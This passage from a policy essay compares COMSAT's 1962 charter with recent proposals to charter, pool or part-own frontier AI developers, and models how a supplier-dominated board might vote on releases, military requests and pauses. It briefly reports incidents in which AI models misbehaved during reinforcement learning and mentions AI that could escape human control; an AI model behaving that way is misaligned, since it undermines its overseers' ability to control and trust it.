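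Until then the company had seemed successful by ordinary business measures, but outsiders could not see whether its investigations were thorough, which was the result that mattered to the public. Outsiders can judge a hybrid by its results only if they can find out what those results are. This also weakens the case for In-Q-Tel, since agencies keep many of their purchases secret.

The public-law argument is strongest when a body can give orders to other people, as Amtrak did through its standards. It is weaker when the body only sells a service or buys shares, because others can refuse to deal with it. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whose work the Congressional Research Service discusses, compared government-backed investment funds and concluded that the government could hold such bodies to account better by enforcing rules from outside than by trying to run them. He did not consider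 boards of directors a very effective control. COMSAT's history supports his view, since the FCC influenced the company much more than the directors appointed by the President did.

### Who can dismiss an appointed director?

A President who can dismiss a director at any time has a good deal of influence over how that director votes. The 1962 Act gave the COMSAT directors appointed by the President three-year terms but did not mention removal. Under an old rule, the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise. Government lawyers concluded in 2003 that the President could dismiss Amtrak's appointed directors without giving a reason. COMSAT was a harder case. The Attorney General had advised in 1962 that its directors held private offices, so a court might have looked to company law instead of the rule for officials.

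Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. The President appointed its directors with the Senate's consent, but Congress specified that it was not a government agency and barred federal officials from controlling it. In April 2025 the White House told three of the five sitting directors that it had ended their appointments. The corporation sued, arguing that the President had no power to dismiss the directors of a private body.

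In June a federal judge declined to issue an order protecting the three directors, but they stayed on. The Justice Department sued them in July. Later that month Congress cancelled the $1.1 billion it had already approved to fund the corporation for two years. The corporation began to close down in August, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

The law was meant to protect the corporation from political control, but the corporation depended on Congress for money. Congress could therefore end its independence by cancelling its appropriation, without settling who had the right to dismiss its directors. COMSAT was less vulnerable to this because its customers paid for its services, so Congress had no appropriation to cancel.

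### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He cited none of these grounds and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

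On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single President. Officials who use that power act on the President's behalf, so the President must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, he argued, voters could not hold the President responsible for what those officials do. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 had treated removal as part of the President's power.

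The Court found that the FTC had executive power because it wrote rules with the force of law, decided cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sued in the name of the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887.

The ruling does not cover every body that Congress creates. Roberts noted that some have no executive power, citing the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which have congressional charters. He did not define the limits of executive power or discuss companies such as COMSAT. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights his remark that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against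 private parties.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In a 2025 emergency order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the Court called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the first two Banks of the United States. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause. According to Ballotpedia, the vote was 5–4, and Governor Lisa Cook kept her job while her case continued. The Court did not decide whether the President had sufficient cause to remove her.

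The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should have this exception, and how closely they must resemble the early Banks. The second Bank is an awkward precedent for protecting the President's appointees, because the President could remove the five directors he appointed. It was independent mainly because private shareholders elected the other twenty. COMSAT's board had a similar structure, but a communications company can't rely on the tradition of central banking to claim the exception.

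### What is left for independent directors

After *Slaughter*, Congress will find it hardest to protect directors from dismissal in the bodies with the most public power. If a corporation can make rules for private companies or punish them, the President can probably dismiss its appointed directors at will. If it has no such power, Congress may still be able to protect them, but they will have less to decide. COMSAT's three directors appointed by the President served on a board of this second kind.

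The Synthetic Fuels Corporation falls between these cases. Its directors did not regulate anyone, but they could commit billions of dollars of public money. The President could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A court today might well treat committing that money as executive power and strike down the limit on removal, though *Slaughter* does not settle the question.

The Congressional Research Service describes other ways Congress can limit a President's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. A law can require a minimum number of members to be present before a board acts. It can also require more than a simple majority, so that on a board divided between the parties, the President's side needs at least one vote from the other party.

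Courts, Congress and the President can each stop a board from acting, but none of them can make it act well. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's board lost its quorum in 1984 and could not make decisions. A President who can dismiss directors can now cause the same paralysis deliberately. A rule requiring votes from both parties also gives less protection if the President can remove the members who disagree.

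Congress could instead let shareholders or other private groups choose most of the directors, as it did for COMSAT. The President could not dismiss those directors at will, but the 2015 case shows that a private company cannot hold regulatory power, so someone else would have to regulate it. The FCC regulated COMSAT. Because the FCC writes binding rules and decides cases much as the FTC does, the President can now probably dismiss its members at will too, so a company with independent directors could still have a regulator that the President controls.

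## Proposals to charter, pool or part-own AI developers

Researchers and American politicians have proposed ways to give governments more say over frontier AI developers. Some want countries to build advanced AI together in a single project. Others would leave the developers as separate companies but require them to hold a federal charter or hand over some of their shares. The proposals borrow from older institutions, including INTELSAT, national banks and Alaska's oil fund.

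### INTELSAT as a model

In March 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that INTELSAT was a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially every economically useful mental task. Others had suggested copying the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar thought INTELSAT fitted better because people would probably use AGI mainly for business. They did not claim that an international project was a good idea.

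In setting up INTELSAT, the United States negotiated with only a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. This made MacAskill and Hadshar hopeful that an AI project could also start quickly, with a small group of countries and an interim agreement.

In exchange for that speed, the United States gave up its majority in the permanent agreements. Forethought concedes that a government would have less reason to accept such a bargain if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

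MacAskill and Hadshar also credit the American government with steering development away from AT&T's medium-altitude satellites, which they think would mainly have served rich countries. They hope an AI project could similarly favour safe and beneficial uses. But COMSAT had not chosen an orbit when it sold its shares, so the government did not know in advance which technology would succeed.

### A 52 per cent vote for the United States

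MacAskill set out a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), including a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". He called it a work in progress and expected many of the specifics to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because advanced chips depend on their industries. MacAskill left out Taiwan, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make China more likely to join later.

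| Holder | Share of equity (%) | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23 | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the vote. The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them. All the other members together could not reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could veto any major decision.

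The two-thirds rule has a weakness, however, because companies and individuals could buy equity but not vote. Suppose they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the treaty counted only equity that carried a vote:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. His draft treaty omits this requirement. INTELSAT's interim rules avoided the problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to COMSAT's.

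The summary and the draft treaty also differ on training outside the project. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs elsewhere. The treaty would let others train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project would therefore license its own competitors, a conflict of interest similar to INTELSAT's when it judged whether rival satellite systems would harm it.

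Like COMSAT, the project would hire companies to do the technical work, and MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, so that it had a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive access to the project's AI, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all trade in AI. Permanent arrangements would replace these within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

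### An allied partnership with a separate regulator

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, had already proposed an allied project that kept the developer and the regulator apart. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) assigned regulation to national authorities, which would assess large training runs in advance and inspect data centres. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that each country's rules worked. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips.

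The United States, its allies and private companies would then train frontier models together. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more as they learned from it, and later bring in the remaining projects. United Research suggested a similar trial period for satellites in 1961.

Belfield thought governments could enforce the chip rule because so few companies make the equipment. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers in the world, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. His plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. He estimated that one training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of them and as much electricity as a city of a million people. If better methods greatly reduced that need, or let developers spread the work over many small sites, a government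 could not control AI by controlling chips.

### Private companies that anyone can invest in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed keeping AGI in private hands, with one or more companies building it and selling shares to people and governments around the world. A company's home government would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a product or developing more advanced models. But that government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could easily seize everything.

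Bostrom's model is the ordinary multinational company. He thinks its main advantage is that courts and investors already know how to protect property, whereas a treaty organisation for AGI would be untested. Foreign governments that owned shares would gain from the company's success and might be less inclined to race against it. He also notes that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project and that a treaty could take too long to negotiate.

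He argues that wide share ownership would be fairer to the world than ownership by the American government. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Bostrom puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide. If the American government owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own everything:

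1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

By this measure national ownership would be slightly more unequal, even if we generously assume that all Americans benefited equally. But the comparison works better for money than for power. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares carry 1,000. One special share could outvote 999 ordinary ones, so someone with 0.1 per cent of the company could control it. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom also wants votes widely spread, but founders who start with control have little reason to give it up.

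### Secrecy, feasibility and concentrated power

A joint project would have to share secrets among governments. AGI could help with spying, cyberattacks and weapons research, so the United States might refuse to show its allies the best models. American export rules kept some military satellite technology from INTELSAT. Forethought suggested that the project could begin with the Five Eyes alone, or give full technical access only to its founding members.

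The 2026 design includes four founding countries from outside the Five Eyes, which gives spies more targets. MacAskill proposes encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and dividing them among the nine founders. Six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. He does not know whether this is technically feasible, and it would mainly protect a model in storage. A model in use would run in data centres, half of them in the United States.

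MacAskill proposes to address that problem by giving the leaders of every founding country access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. If each could act alone, New Zealand could halt a project in which the United States had most of the votes. The switches would give small members much more power than their shares do, but using one would be so drastic that they might deter only the worst abuses.

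It is also unclear why the United States would join. The possible reasons MacAskill gives are shared costs, access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. He adds that allies could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to supply China instead. He admits that such threats are far from likely at present and would become realistic mainly if leaders expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly. He thinks they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case the main attraction would be sharing costs. But he doubts that politicians would easily find even $1 trillion for one project.

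The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer, because MacAskill wants a monopoly. A project without rivals could pause for a few months without anyone overtaking it, but it would also hold enormous power. He counts this among his main doubts, along with slow and poor decisions. He replies that countries in a coalition fear one another and will insist on checks. The founders' consent to major decisions would be such a check, but the United States could decide everything else alone. A ban on outside training would also remove competition, which eventually did the most to discipline INTELSAT.

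### Senator Sanders's public half

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in new shares until the government held half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half of the company. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business first.

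The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office put the new fund's value at $7 trillion. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* proposes paying out 5 per cent a year:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

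That is a little over $1,000 for each American. But the fund would hold shares, so it could pay out cash only if the companies paid dividends or it sold some of the shares. The bill does not require it to sell any, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, but the companies would then have less money to spend on research or safety.

Sanders wants control as well as money. Under the Senate bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose the public's representatives on each company's board. The President would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and nobody who had worked for one of the companies in the previous two years could serve. The commission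 would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The bill fixes one of the main weaknesses of COMSAT's presidential directors, who owed their duty to the company and had no instructions from the government. The fund's directors would have five stated goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these even when that cost the company money, and nobody could sue them for it.

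The directors elected by a public fund could also far outnumber the three government-appointed directors on COMSAT's board. In most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win the board seats, so a fund with half of the votes could fill every seat unless all the other shareholders united against it. Even then, the Constitution probably would not bind the company under the test in *Lebron*, because Congress would not have created the company.

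The commission's independence is less secure. The bill would let the President remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A court could well call the new commission's work executive power, because it would sit inside the Treasury and manage trillions of dollars of public property, even though it would not regulate companies in the usual way. If it did, the President could dismiss commissioners at will and gain influence over half the votes in every large AI company.

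The bill has made little progress. Sanders was its only sponsor, and the last action that BillTrack50 (2026) lists is its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reported in August that a congressional study had warned of constitutional challenges. One likely objection is that the bill would take property without compensation, because it would halve shareholders' stake and pay them nothing.

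### A share of profits or a share of control

A few weeks after Sanders introduced his bill, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a different kind of government stake to Trump administration officials, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Altman said he wanted Americans to share in the gains from AI. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested other possible motives, such as pleasing President Trump or winning government contracts.

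Altman wanted other AI companies to follow, but eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest in government stakes by June. Trump said on 5 June that such a stake could be "a partnership with the American public". Columbia Gorge News reported that Sanders dismissed Trump's and the companies' approach as giving "5% of our profits back into the government".

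Wu asks which kinds of ownership spread the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. Either is possible without the other. A government could own non-voting shares and collect billions but have no say in whether a company releases a dangerous model. It could also have a veto over such releases without owning anything. Sanders's bill is meant to provide both money and control, while the reason Altman gave for his offer concerned only money.

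The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how a large holding can bring little formal control. According to LPE Project, a website about law and political economy, the government agreed to vote for management's board candidates and proposals, with a few exceptions. It also converted into shares $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had been due to receive in stages as it met certain targets. The government became one of Intel's largest owners but could no longer withhold the money if Intel fell behind.

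Klaassen (2026) argues in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the government took stakes in 40 companies to gain control and has no plan to sell them. The Intel example seems to contradict this, but a government can influence a company without voting its shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that other directors might defer to the government's representatives because they fear retaliation. A regulator or large customer can create that fear without owning shares, but owning them gives it another opportunity to do so.

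The same think tank objects that Sanders's fund would own half of every major competitor. The fund's directors would pursue the same goals at each company and might vote alike, which could reduce competition. American law already restricts people from serving on the boards of rival companies for this reason. Sanders's bill tries to prevent the problem by forbidding the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates how rivals compete. But the ban could also prevent the directors from persuading two developers to delay dangerous models at the same time. Each company would find it easier to wait if the other did too, but a court might call this coordination.

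### Should the government own AI at all?

Adam Thierer rejects all such proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation, and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both would lead officials to decide which companies deserve support and which uses of AI are worthwhile, whereas competing companies find this out by trying different things and sometimes failing. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

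The FCC used similar reasoning in 1972 when it opened the domestic satellite market to every qualified company. Thierer's argument is strongest against a project like MacAskill's, which would ban competitors. It is weaker against a small, non-voting stake in profits, since an owner without votes cannot choose a company's products.

Even that kind of stake could affect competition. In another article, the American Action Forum notes that the government would for the first time own part of an industry's dominant companies, and might protect them from newcomers. A government that earned money whenever OpenAI's profits rose would have a reason to regulate the company gently. An ordinary tax on profits also gives the government an interest in high profits, but it treats newcomers and established companies alike.

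Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the benefits of public stakes for civic life. Those benefits depend on how the government uses its shares. Citizens who own part of a company may take more interest in how it behaves, but a deal like Intel's gives them little chance to act on that interest.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further than Sanders and favours full nationalisation. Full ownership would remove the conflict between public and private shareholders that troubled COMSAT and USEC, but it would not guarantee that managers served the public. USEC concealed Russia's offer of more weapons uranium while it was still wholly government-owned. Bostrom also warns that a government might run such a project in secret. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President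 Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A state that alone controlled AGI could automate much of its police work, propaganda and military, and would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

### A federal charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington announced a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). The charter would be a federal licence that every AI company would need to do business in the United States. The government would shut down companies that broke the charter's terms or endangered the public. Existing federal and state laws would still apply.

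Jayapal models her charter on those of national banks rather than on COMSAT's. Congress wrote COMSAT's charter for a single company with a particular job, while bank charters let many companies do the same kind of business on standard conditions, under constant supervision. Jayapal would add testing before release, an idea she takes from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

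- A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. It also could not run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in fields such as retail and banking.
- Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board.
- Its executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that it was following the rules.
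- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.
- Federal safety inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would license companies worth less than $1 billion and supervise the whole industry. Congress would have to approve larger companies, including all the leading frontier developers. All charters would need renewal every ten years.

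A vote in Congress every ten years would make the largest companies' position less like that of a national bank, which a federal agency normally approves, and more like that of the second Bank of the United States, whose charter President Jackson refused to renew. Regular renewal would give the public considerable power over AI companies, but it would also give the companies a strong reason to spend money on elections and give politicians a chance to demand favours.

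| Proposal | Who would own the developers | Who would decide | Who would license them | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Member countries and outside investors would own the project | Governors from the larger investing countries, with 52% of votes for the United States | The project itself | INTELSAT |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | A partnership of governments and companies | The partners, led by the United States | National regulators | The nuclear energy system, for regulation |
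| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Investors worldwide | Company boards | The host government, through its regulations | The multinational company |
| Sovereign wealth fund (U.S. Senate) | The public and private investors, half each | Company boards, with directors chosen by a federal commission | Nobody | Alaska's Permanent Fund |
| National AI Charter Act (Broadband Breakfast) | Private investors | Company boards, with three reserved seats | Congress or the new authority | National banks |

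The three reserved seats would probably matter less than the testing and licensing. COMSAT's three presidential directors had little effect on a board of fifteen, and Jayapal's would have as little if the other members agreed. They would be better informed, though, because the chief safety officer would report to the board and the executives would have to sign the quarterly certificates. Their effect would also depend heavily on who chose them.

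In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that AI's harms share causes in the market's structure and the pursuit of profit, so separate laws on privacy, children and jobs will not be enough. Her framework would therefore ban both AI that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI to set prices by monitoring customers. This breadth could bring together many people with different complaints about AI, but it could also unite many companies against the bill and leave the new authority with far more to supervise than the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

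Splitting AI systems from infrastructure would be especially disruptive. Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, rents out computing power and develops its own models, so it would have to choose between the two businesses. Like the FCC's plan to divide COMSAT, the split is meant to stop one business from giving another an unfair advantage. The framework does not define an "AI company" or specify how the restrictions would apply to different corporate structures, so it is not yet clear how many businesses would have to break up.

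The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs the equivalent of a licensing system. It says officials decide what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them, under a framework that the White House has refused to publish. eWeek reports that the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the center is right, Congress is choosing whether to write a licensing system itself or let the President keep running one without it. Jayapal's charter would at least set the conditions in law and make them public.

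The threat to revoke a charter will work only if companies believe it. Regulators never used such a power against USEC or Intelsat, and doing so would also have hurt those companies' customers. A government that depended on one AI developer would likewise hurt itself by revoking that developer's charter. Jayapal's plan to have many smaller companies would help, since customers of a company that lost its charter could move to another. MacAskill's single project would have no such replacement. On 28 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Jayapal's proposal was still a framework and that she had not introduced a bill.

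## COMSAT's terms applied to a present-day AI developer

None of these proposals would put an existing AI developer under COMSAT's charter. If Congress did, the developer would remain a private, profit-making company, and the government would own none of it. Cloud and chip companies would take the carriers' half of the shares, because they sell to the developer, buy from it and in some cases compete with it. Other investors would buy the rest, and the President would appoint three of the fifteen directors.

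### Who would gain control

Suppliers already own a large part of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the company forecast that its two main cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, would own 14.7% and 13.7% after the sale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

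However, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock and says the company offered only one for sale. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, while a trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

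The 1962 terms were meant to protect the public, but they would first reverse this arrangement by moving power from the founders to the suppliers. Founders who voted as a group would count as one ordinary shareholder and could own no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares. The suppliers would gain votes and six board seats.

Applying COMSAT's terms to an AI developer would also bring competitors together. Levin thought that without Congress's approval, antitrust law would probably have presumed a joint venture like COMSAT unlawful, because the company and its main owners sold in the same market. He worried that rivals who ran one business together would find it easier to fix prices or divide markets in their other businesses. Cloud companies that build their own AI models would pose the same danger if they jointly owned an AI developer.

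Suppose that one cloud company owns 22 per cent of the developer, a second owns 16 per cent and a chipmaker owns 12. Under COMSAT's cumulative voting, a supplier needs just over one-seventh of the suppliers' half, or 14.3 per cent, to be sure of each seat:

22 ÷ 50 = 44%, enough for three seats

16 ÷ 50 = 32%, enough for two seats

12 ÷ 50 = 24%, enough for one seat

This is the same split that AT&T, ITT and the smaller carriers had on COMSAT's board.

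### Three decisions

The table is based on the assumptions that the suppliers' directors follow their employers' financial interests and that the directors elected by other shareholders usually support management, which made the proposal in each case. The last column shows what happens if the suppliers' directors abstain because of a conflict of interest, as COMSAT's carrier directors were supposed to do.

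| Proposal | Suppliers' directors | Other shareholders' directors | Presidential directors | If all fifteen vote | If suppliers abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a risky model | 6 for | 6 for | 3 against | Passes 12–3 | Passes 6–3 |
| Refuse a military request | 6 against | 6 for | 3 against | Fails 6–9 | Passes 6–3 |
| Pause training | 6 against | 4 for, 2 against | 3 for | Fails 7–8 | Passes 7–2 |

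Suppliers would want the developer to release the model because customers would then use more computing power. A cloud company with a competing model might prefer a delay, but its three directors and the President's three would lose nine to six. To stop the release, the presidential directors would need the votes of five other directors. The Attorney General could ask a court to block the release, but only if Congress had included safety among the company's legal purposes.

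The board's vote on the military request is harder to predict. The President's appointees would probably side with the government, and the suppliers might too, to protect their own defence contracts. Even a vote to refuse might not be final. Congress made COMSAT a common carrier and told the President to take "all necessary steps" to make the system available for general government purposes. The Attorney General could sue as soon as the company threatened to neglect its duties under the Act.

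A developer on these terms could therefore lose much of its freedom to refuse to serve the armed forces. That would be a bigger loss for an AI company than it was for COMSAT, because COMSAT's satellites only relayed messages, while a model might analyse intercepted calls or help choose targets. Lawmakers who wanted a developer to be able to refuse such work would have to write an exception into the charter.

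A pause would cost the suppliers most. Anthropic has committed itself to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by the estimate of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the company can pay its chip rent with loans from Broadcom and that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, three months' interest would come to about $0.9 billion:

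$42 billion × 9% ÷ 4 ≈ $0.9 billion

In the table, the pause fails by one vote. If one more of the other shareholders' directors supported it, it would pass eight to seven, with the President's appointees casting the deciding votes. If the suppliers' directors abstained, the presidential directors would need only two votes from the other six.

Even if the developer won the vote, its suppliers would still have power over it because it would owe them money. Levin saw a similar problem in AT&T's position as COMSAT's main customer. He thought the law could limit a company's shares and board seats fairly easily, but that power based on heavy use of the system was harder to control. He doubted that anything except access to a second system would work. For an AI developer, that would mean being able to move its work to another cloud or another kind of chip.

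On these assumptions, removing the presidential directors changes none of the three results. The release would still pass 12–0, the refusal would still fail on a 6–6 tie, and the pause would still fail 4–8. The rule on abstaining changes two of the results, but almost every important decision at an AI developer affects how much computing power it buys. If the suppliers' directors abstained whenever their employers had money at stake, they would seldom vote, and there would be little reason to give them seats.

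### The controls outside the boardroom

In 1962 Congress also gave federal agencies powers over COMSAT that did not depend on its board. The FCC, for example, had to secure equal access. For an AI model, equal access would mean the developer could not give its owners a lower price or an earlier release than their competitors. Levin thought favourable prices for owners were a more immediate danger than shutting others out, and he suggested uniform prices and close checks on the company's accounts.

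Equal access is easier to justify for telephone circuits than for a model that could help its user break into computers. A regulator would need to let the developer refuse customers because they are dangerous, but not because they compete with it. The regulator could do this by deciding who counts as an "authorized user", a term that Congress left undefined in 1962. The government has no comparable general power over AI developers today. Antitrust law can stop some kinds of discrimination, but AI developers are not common carriers.

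The FCC also had to make sure that COMSAT bought its equipment competitively. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to invite bids for chips and data centres, including from companies that owned none of its shares. Levin pointed out that owners could get round such a rule by persuading the company to choose a design that suited their own products, or by using what they learned on the board to prepare a better bid. If a developer designed its models around one owner's chips, only that owner could win the contract, even if the bidding was run honestly. No federal regulator is now responsible for overseeing how AI developers choose their chips.

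The FCC's power over technical plans would matter more for safety. COMSAT needed the FCC's approval for the design of its system. Congress also told the FCC to prevent substantial additions that the public interest did not require, and to order additions that would serve the public interest. This was the closest the 1962 Act came to letting a regulator stop the company from expanding. A similar power over an AI developer could let a regulator decide whether to approve a large training run or a new data centre before the developer paid for it.

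Whether the regulator used this power would depend on timing. Levin noted that the FCC had never taken away a licence to force a company to adopt better technology, and he doubted that it would withdraw approval after a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator that first saw a model after training would face the same pressure to approve it. If the Center for American Progress is right, the closest equivalent today is the White House's unpublished framework for model releases.

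COMSAT could reach orbit only on NASA's rockets, which might have been the government's strongest control over the company. But Congress gave up much of the power to refuse a launch by requiring NASA to launch any system the FCC had approved, provided the company paid. Levin realised that NASA might have to launch a design it had advised against.

NASA could still have bargained over the price. Levin suggested that it charge COMSAT less if the company shared more of its technical information. The government would find it harder to strike such a bargain with an AI developer because, as Forethought notes, private companies own almost all the chips. Export law lets the government stop chips from going abroad, but it has no domestic equivalent of a launch pad that every developer must use.

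### How the industries differ

COMSAT had no rival when it began, but several companies now build frontier models. If only one of them were chartered, the others could still release models like the one it held back, or keep training while it paused. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators even if others do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The 1962 terms bound a single company, so they would not make the others slow down.

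Developers can sometimes slow down despite rivalry. After a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Rivalry also gives customers alternatives, so a regulator could punish one developer without cutting off everyone who relied on AI.

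AI also changes faster than satellites did. A satellite's design was final at launch, so one review settled the main questions for years. An AI developer can change a model after release, and may use a more capable one internally before the public sees it. Approval at release would come too late for that internal use. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, favours regular reviews of a whole company over reviews tied to each public release.

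Forethought compares INTELSAT with an international AI project and considers four differences. It thinks agreement is easier for AI because the benefits could be much larger and the United States depends more on its allies, but harder because AI has more important military uses and governments have played a smaller part in developing it.

The argument about benefits begins from the size of the two markets, about $23 billion for satellite communications and more than $600 billion for AI:

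$600 billion ÷ $23 billion ≈ 26

Forethought reasons that allies might accept a small share if the total were enormous. That is plausible, but a larger total also gives the leading country more to lose by sharing. In the 1960s the United States wanted partners partly to win support in the Cold War, a motive that did not depend on the size of the market. Within a single company, larger profits would only make the suppliers' directors more reluctant to pause.

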